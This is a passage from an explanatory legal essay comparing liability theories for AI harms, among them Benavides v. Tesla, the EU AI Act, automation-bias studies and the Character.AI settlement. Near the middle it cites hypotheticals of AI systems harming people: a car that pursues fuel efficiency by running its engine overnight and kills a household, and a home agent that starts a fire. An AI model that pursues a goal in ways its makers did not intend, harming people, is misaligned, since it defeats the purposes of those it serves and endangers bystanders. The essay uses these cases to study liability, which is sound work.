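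This ruling is encouraging for the education theory because it treats the way a company delivers information as part of its duty. It also shows what evidence a claim about training needs. Another expert, Alan Moore, wanted to testify that Tesla trained new owners too little. Bloom excluded that opinion because Moore had not explained what McGee should have learned or how it would have made the crash less likely. She admitted Cummings's opinion on the same subject. Cummings had cited McGee's testimony that nobody had trained him, his mistaken belief that the car would stop, and the acknowledgment by Tesla's own experts that drivers learn mainly by trial and error.

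In three months of ownership, McGee had also triggered 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot back on. Tesla's records therefore showed that its instructions were not working on him, but it didn't give him more training or significantly restrict his access. Under the education theory, that would count against Tesla, as similar evidence did against Uber.

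Information also mattered to the design claim. In Florida, a product can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's statements help create those expectations. A company that is frank about what its system cannot do may therefore strengthen its defense against design claims as well as warning claims.

But Bloom dismissed the victims' claim for negligent misrepresentation, which rested on what Tesla had told the public. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an analysis by a law firm that defends companies, explains that Tesla had no direct duty to the victims that could support a claim based on reliance. Their warning claim, over what Tesla had failed to tell McGee, survived even though they were bystanders. Madsen's objection in *Taylor*, that nobody can enforce a duty owed to somebody else, did not block it.

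### Dividing the damages

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, leaving 67% for McGee. This is comparative fault, which divides responsibility for one harm among several parties by percentage. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, which pay for the victims' losses, was about $43 million, so the total must have been about $130 million:

$43 million ÷ 0.33 ≈ $130 million

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant. They make up more than four-fifths of the roughly $243 million Tesla owes.

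Smart and colleagues suggest that their theory could help juries choose such percentages. They cite another part of the *Restatement*, which tells courts to consider how aware each party was of the risk it created, and how strongly its conduct was connected to the harm. Test results and records of what one company told another would be useful evidence of both. But the jury's figure of 33% for Tesla does not show how much was for poor warnings and how much for poor design. Percentages also matter only if there was a duty. The families in the Cirrus case lost for lack of one, even though the jury assigned 75% of the negligence to the companies responsible for the missing lesson.

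After the trial, Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that Tesla had no duty to warn. Bloom upheld the verdict and refused a new trial, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. The case then went to a federal appeals court. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to overturn the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported that month. If the limit applies to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million, but if it applies to the full $130 million, the punitive award is already well below the limit.

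### Rules that require education directly

Some regulators require education before anybody is hurt. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2018, a manufacturer that wants to sell or lease autonomous vehicles to the public must submit a plan for educating users about the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself and any restrictions on the technology. This requirement is close to the theory's fourth duty, but it does not apply to systems such as Autopilot that need constant supervision, even though overreliance is a particular danger with them. The department began revising its rules in 2025.

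The department can refuse, suspend or revoke a manufacturer's permit. The rules do not give injured people a separate right to compensation, but a breach could help them in court. Under California's Evidence Code, courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety regulation and the breach caused the kind of injury the regulation was meant to prevent, to someone the regulation was meant to protect. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption.

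The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties to inform further up the supply chain. Article 13 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to give the organisations that use it instructions covering its purpose, its tested accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. Article 25 requires providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information the supplier will share, which resembles the developer's duty to inform the procurer. Article 4 requires providers and the organisations that use AI to take measures to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use these systems sensibly, but it does not cover teaching customers. Cars are largely outside the Act's direct requirements because they have their own safety legislation.

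These are the provisions as adopted in 2024. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules and replacing the Article 4 duty with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage AI literacy, so the original wording and dates may no longer match what companies must do.

In the 2024 text, a provider that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act sets no specific fine for breaching Article 4. Neither article entitles an injured person to compensation, but a separate EU directive on product liability may. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the harm that occurred. Instructions that fall short of Article 13 could well count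 as such a breach. A failure to train staff under Article 4 is less likely to count, because it concerns how an organisation prepares its employees rather than the safety of a product.

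## Can education carry this weight, and what do rival approaches offer?

Few scholars appear to have discussed the education theory directly. Selbst singles it out as an exception and draws on it to explain the handoff problem. The only other exception he names is Kowert's *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* (2017), which also deals with negligence by software developers. Kowert thinks it unwise to hold developers liable for everything or for nothing, and expects comparative fault to divide the responsibility.

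The most serious objections therefore come from elsewhere, mainly from experiments on how people use automation and from rival proposals about who should pay.

### When informed people still fail

The education theory depends on people acting on what they are told, but even people who almost certainly had the information they needed have failed to do so. Smart and colleagues themselves quote a report that Ford engineers assigned to monitor the company's self-driving cars from behind the wheel dozed off so often that Ford decided to skip cars that drive themselves but may suddenly need the driver to take over.

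Teaching people about a system's limits may even make them slower to react. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared three groups in a driving simulator. One group received no training, one learned about the limitations of the driver-assistance system, and one learned about the driver's responsibilities. When there was no sign of trouble on the road, the drivers who had studied their responsibilities took fewer long glances at a distracting task than either of the other groups. The drivers who had studied the limitations took over more slowly than those with no training.

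This is awkward for a theory whose duties mostly concern disclosing limitations. But a single simulator study doesn't justify withholding that information from drivers, who also need to know when not to use a system. Interviews in an earlier thesis (DeGuzman, 2023) suggested that training about limitations could make inexperienced drivers less interested in driver assistance. The thesis treats this as an unintended consequence, but a driver who decides against a system after learning its limitations has arguably used the information well. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) reports that training can improve drivers' understanding but that little is known about which features make it effective, so a court would struggle to say exactly what a company should have taught.

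Doctors have similar trouble. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three patients. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of participants consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

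The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped. It also did not test a warning about the particular kind of error the doctors would meet, which the education theory would require. It does show that doctors can still make many mistakes after a general course in AI.

Adding more warnings can backfire too. Selbst cites research by Michael Greenberg and Susan Ridgely on software that alerts doctors to dangerous drug combinations. Such software often gives so many alerts that doctors ignore them or switch them off. A company that fears liability for a missing warning still has a reason to add another, even if each addition makes the rest easier to miss. The software also keeps a record of doctors ignoring alerts or switching them off, which may help shift blame onto them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", because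 they absorb the blame for a system they had limited control over.

Selbst sees two ways for negligence law to handle the handoff problem. Courts could demand extraordinary attention from drivers, which would lead fewer people to use the technology, or they could excuse ordinary lapses, which would leave more victims uncompensated. Smart and colleagues' rule avoids this choice by requiring a procurer to redesign or withhold a system when warnings cannot work, which moves responsibility to the company that relied on the warning.

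But this reply brings the theory very close to the law on defective design. Under the common "risk-utility" test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. When the question in a case is whether a car should have been designed to monitor its driver more closely or to stop, education matters mainly as evidence that the company knew its instructions were not working.

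### Errors that users cannot recognise

The doctors in Pakistan could in principle have spotted the planted errors, but Selbst is more worried about errors that even an expert cannot spot. Suppose a diagnostic tool flags a rare disease that a doctor had not considered. The tool is useful because it finds patterns that doctors miss, so her disagreement with it is not good evidence that it is wrong. If she gives an unusual treatment that the tool recommends and the patient gets worse, she may never find out whether the standard treatment would have been better. Selbst concludes that if adopting the tool was reasonable, a doctor cannot be negligent for missing an error that no human could detect.

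Better explanations solve only part of this problem. Selbst describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk, probably because they sought help early and hospitals treated them urgently. Its designers had made the model easy to inspect, so people could see that the result made no medical sense. If the model had linked pneumonia to skin cancer instead, doctors would not have known whether the link made sense.

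The education theory can still apply before anybody uses the tool. A hospital cannot sensibly decide whether to buy it without knowing how often it errs and on which patients the developer tested it. As in the surgical robot case, the hospital may need this information more than the doctor does. But the information will not help a patient who suffers one of the errors the hospital knowingly accepted.

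Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, avoids the question of what anybody knew. He would call an AI system negligent if it causes injuries more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. To take invented figures, suppose that human drivers cause 900 injuries in 900 million miles, and automated cars cause 50 in 100 million. The combined rate is

(900 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 0.95 injuries per million miles

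so a company whose cars cause 0.7 injuries per million miles passes. If automated cars later cover 900 million miles at their old rate and humans cover the other 100 million, the combined rate falls to 0.55. The same company would then be negligent, although its cars were no worse than before.

This standard rises as the technology improves, and a victim does not have to identify a missing test. However, a company could conceal a known hazard and still meet the standard if its cars were safe enough on average, whereas it would be at fault under the education theory.

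### Harms that nobody predicted

The law professor Ryan Calo imagines a hybrid car whose makers allow it to experiment with saving fuel. The car learns that it performs more efficiently if it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine in the garage all night and kills the household with carbon monoxide. The makers had considered the risk of crashes but not of poisoning. Selbst, who quotes the example, considers it unrealistic for a car that can only drive, but accepts that such surprises may become a problem if AI grows more autonomous and takes on more functions.

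Under the education theory, an unknown unknown of this kind is nobody's fault, unless a court decides that the makers should have checked what an experimenting car does while parked. Strict liability would compensate the victims either way. David Vladeck, another law professor, gave four reasons for adopting it in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which Smart and colleagues quote at length. Compensating people injured through no fault of their own is valuable in itself. The companies that create driverless vehicles can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Everybody avoids the expense of litigating over fault that may be impossible to establish. And a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than a "quixotic search" for somebody to blame.

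To illustrate the second reason, suppose a company expects its 1,000 robots to cause one $200,000 injury. It can cover the cost by adding $200 to the price of each robot. It still has a reason to test them, because it saves money whenever a precaution costs less than the injuries it prevents.

Vladeck's argument is especially persuasive when the victims are bystanders. Elaine Herzberg and Naibel Benavides Leon never received a manual and had no chance to decline the risk. The education theory protects bystanders only indirectly, through what companies tell users or the rule on redesign. *Just Strict Liability* adds a moral argument to the economic one. It argues that handing the care we owe other people to a machine that cannot care can be wrong in itself, even when doing so is efficient and low-risk.

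*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American product liability claims about design and warnings have moved from strict liability towards a negligence standard, so Vladeck's proposal would be a real change. The same article considers private insurance a more efficient way to cover losses that are nobody's fault. Insurance would pay victims who had bought cover, but would give developers little reason to test their systems.

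Strict liability also leaves the companies to divide the loss among themselves. Vladeck noted that the sensors and computers in a driverless car may be prone to undetectable failure, and may come from a company other than the car's manufacturer. The education theory could help a manufacturer that had compensated a pedestrian recover the money from a supplier that had concealed a sensor's limits.

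*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) keeps negligence but argues that unpredictability results from developers' "abstraction choices", in which they favour performance over designs that people can understand and deliberately let systems act without supervision. In one of Abungu's examples, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) controls a home's appliances and starts a fire by turning on the stove while the resident is asleep. The developer will probably argue that nobody could have foreseen that sequence of events.

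Abungu proposes relaxing foreseeability when courts decide whether a duty of care exists. Courts would accept as a general matter that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misuse or misalignment (pursuing something other than what people intended). They would still examine foreseeability in detail, as a question of fact, when deciding whether the developer breached the duty and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the harm.

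Smart and colleagues also acknowledge that developers give up control in exchange for flexibility. They see this as a reason to require disclosure, while Abungu would hold developers responsible for the results. The two proposals work well together. Abungu's rule would stop a court from dismissing the fire victim's case on the ground that the developer owed her no duty. The victim would still have to show what the developer did wrong, which she could do by pointing to a missing test.

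### Proving what went wrong

She might have great difficulty finding that missing test. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), someone injured by a robot may need experts to analyse its design, its operating logs and the instructions given to users. Even then, linking a detection failure to a particular movement of the robot would be very difficult. Under the education theory, she would have to search for omissions in dealings between companies that she was never part of.

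Casey (2019) replies in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that nobody has to find a faulty line of code. The title adapts *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", a doctrine that lets courts infer negligence from the kind of accident that does not normally happen without it. The usual example is a barrel of flour falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by.

Casey's main case study is a collision in San Francisco in December 2017. A self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began to change lanes at 12 miles per hour. When a minivan ahead slowed, the car returned to its original lane and clipped Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson in their report, but he sued General Motors, alleging that the car itself had driven negligently. Casey argues that modern vehicles record accidents in such detail that their data can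 show who was at fault without any analysis of the software.

The inference is weaker when careful companies also have surprising accidents, which is where Smart and colleagues start. Imagine that one company in ten skips an important test and that its robots crash three times as often as everybody else's. If all the fleets are the same size, the share of crashes that involve a careless company is

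(0.1 × 3) ÷ (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.25

Only a quarter of crashes would then involve carelessness, so a crash alone would be weak evidence of it. A log showing that the robot detected someone and kept going would be much stronger evidence.

The education theory can also ease the problem by shifting part of the burden of proof to the company. Smart and colleagues expect a company that skips a test to "demonstrate" that the test was not worth the cost. Read literally, this would require the company to justify skipping the test once the victim had pointed to an untested condition. Ordinary negligence law leaves the burden of proof on the victim, so a court would have to choose to make that change.

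### Models without a fixed purpose

A procurer can describe the job of a warehouse robot, but nobody can list every use of a foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and used for conversation, programming and much else. Agents add to the difficulty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a user who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send the text. The paper is more doubtful that users can foresee what an agent will do when it makes hundreds of decisions after a single instruction. It expects users' negligence to matter more as the risks become common knowledge.

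Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nevertheless defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main basis of liability for foundation models. He considers it flexible enough for a technology with many uses, and better than its rivals at accounting for benefits that go to people other than the developer. He would add a "malfunction doctrine", under which a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model had behaved much like a person committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or had clearly failed legitimate expectations of safety.

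Ramakrishnan also identifies a central problem for the education theory. The threat of liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them, because investigating a danger creates evidence that they knew about it. Smart and colleagues can reply that failing to look is also a fault. But a court can enforce that only if someone outside the company can work out what the developer should have looked for, which is hardest with new and poorly understood risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts must check developers' work before anybody is hurt, and the education theory seems to need these checks too.

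The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot ended without settling what a developer must disclose. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her claims included defective design, negligence and a failure to warn users or parents, according to Darrow, a legal-technology company. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was not a product and that the First Amendment protected it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported. The judge also let the case continue against Google, because its alleged involvement supported the theory that it had helped integrate its models into the chatbot.

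That part of the ruling suggests that liability may reach further up the supply chain, to the company the education theory would call the developer. But the ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury decided whether the warnings were inadequate or whether better ones would have made a difference.

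Smart and colleagues' examples are robots, but the duties they propose could apply to a case like this. A developer cannot test every conversation, but it can test how a model responds when users mention suicide and report the results to the companies that deploy the model. It can also say whether its tests included very long conversations or simulated teenage users. A deployer that expects teenage users would have to tell the developer and test its own characters. If nobody had tested long conversations, the model's behavior in them would be a known unknown, and the deployer could run the tests or limit how long conversations last. Where a warning could not realistically protect a 14-year-old, the company would have to change the product or keep him off it.

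### The approaches compared

Courts may not have to choose one rule for every kind of AI. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey propose different approaches for different harms in *Untangling AI Liability*, whose abstract Robinette reproduces. They ask whether tort law can manage such variety in what looks from a distance like a single subject. The main candidates differ in what they demand of victims and in the behaviour they encourage:

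| Approach | What the victim must prove | Who pays | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education theory | A worthwhile test or disclosure was missing and would probably have prevented the harm | Developer, procurer or end-user, according to fault | Testing and candour about limits |
| Design-defect law (risk-utility test) | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger | Manufacturer or seller | Safer design |
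| Strict liability (Vladeck) | The system caused the injury | Manufacturer | Any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents |
| Relaxed foreseeability (Abungu) | Breach and causation, with duty easier to establish | Developer | More predictable systems |
| Inference from the accident (Casey) | Circumstances that point to negligence | Whoever the evidence implicates | Avoiding accidents that look careless |
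| Malfunction doctrine (Ramakrishnan) | The model behaved like a wrongdoer or clearly failed legitimate safety expectations | Developer | Preventing flagrant misbehaviour |
| Statistical negligence (Diamantis) | The system injures people more often than the combined human and AI rate | Company responsible for the AI | Beating the average |
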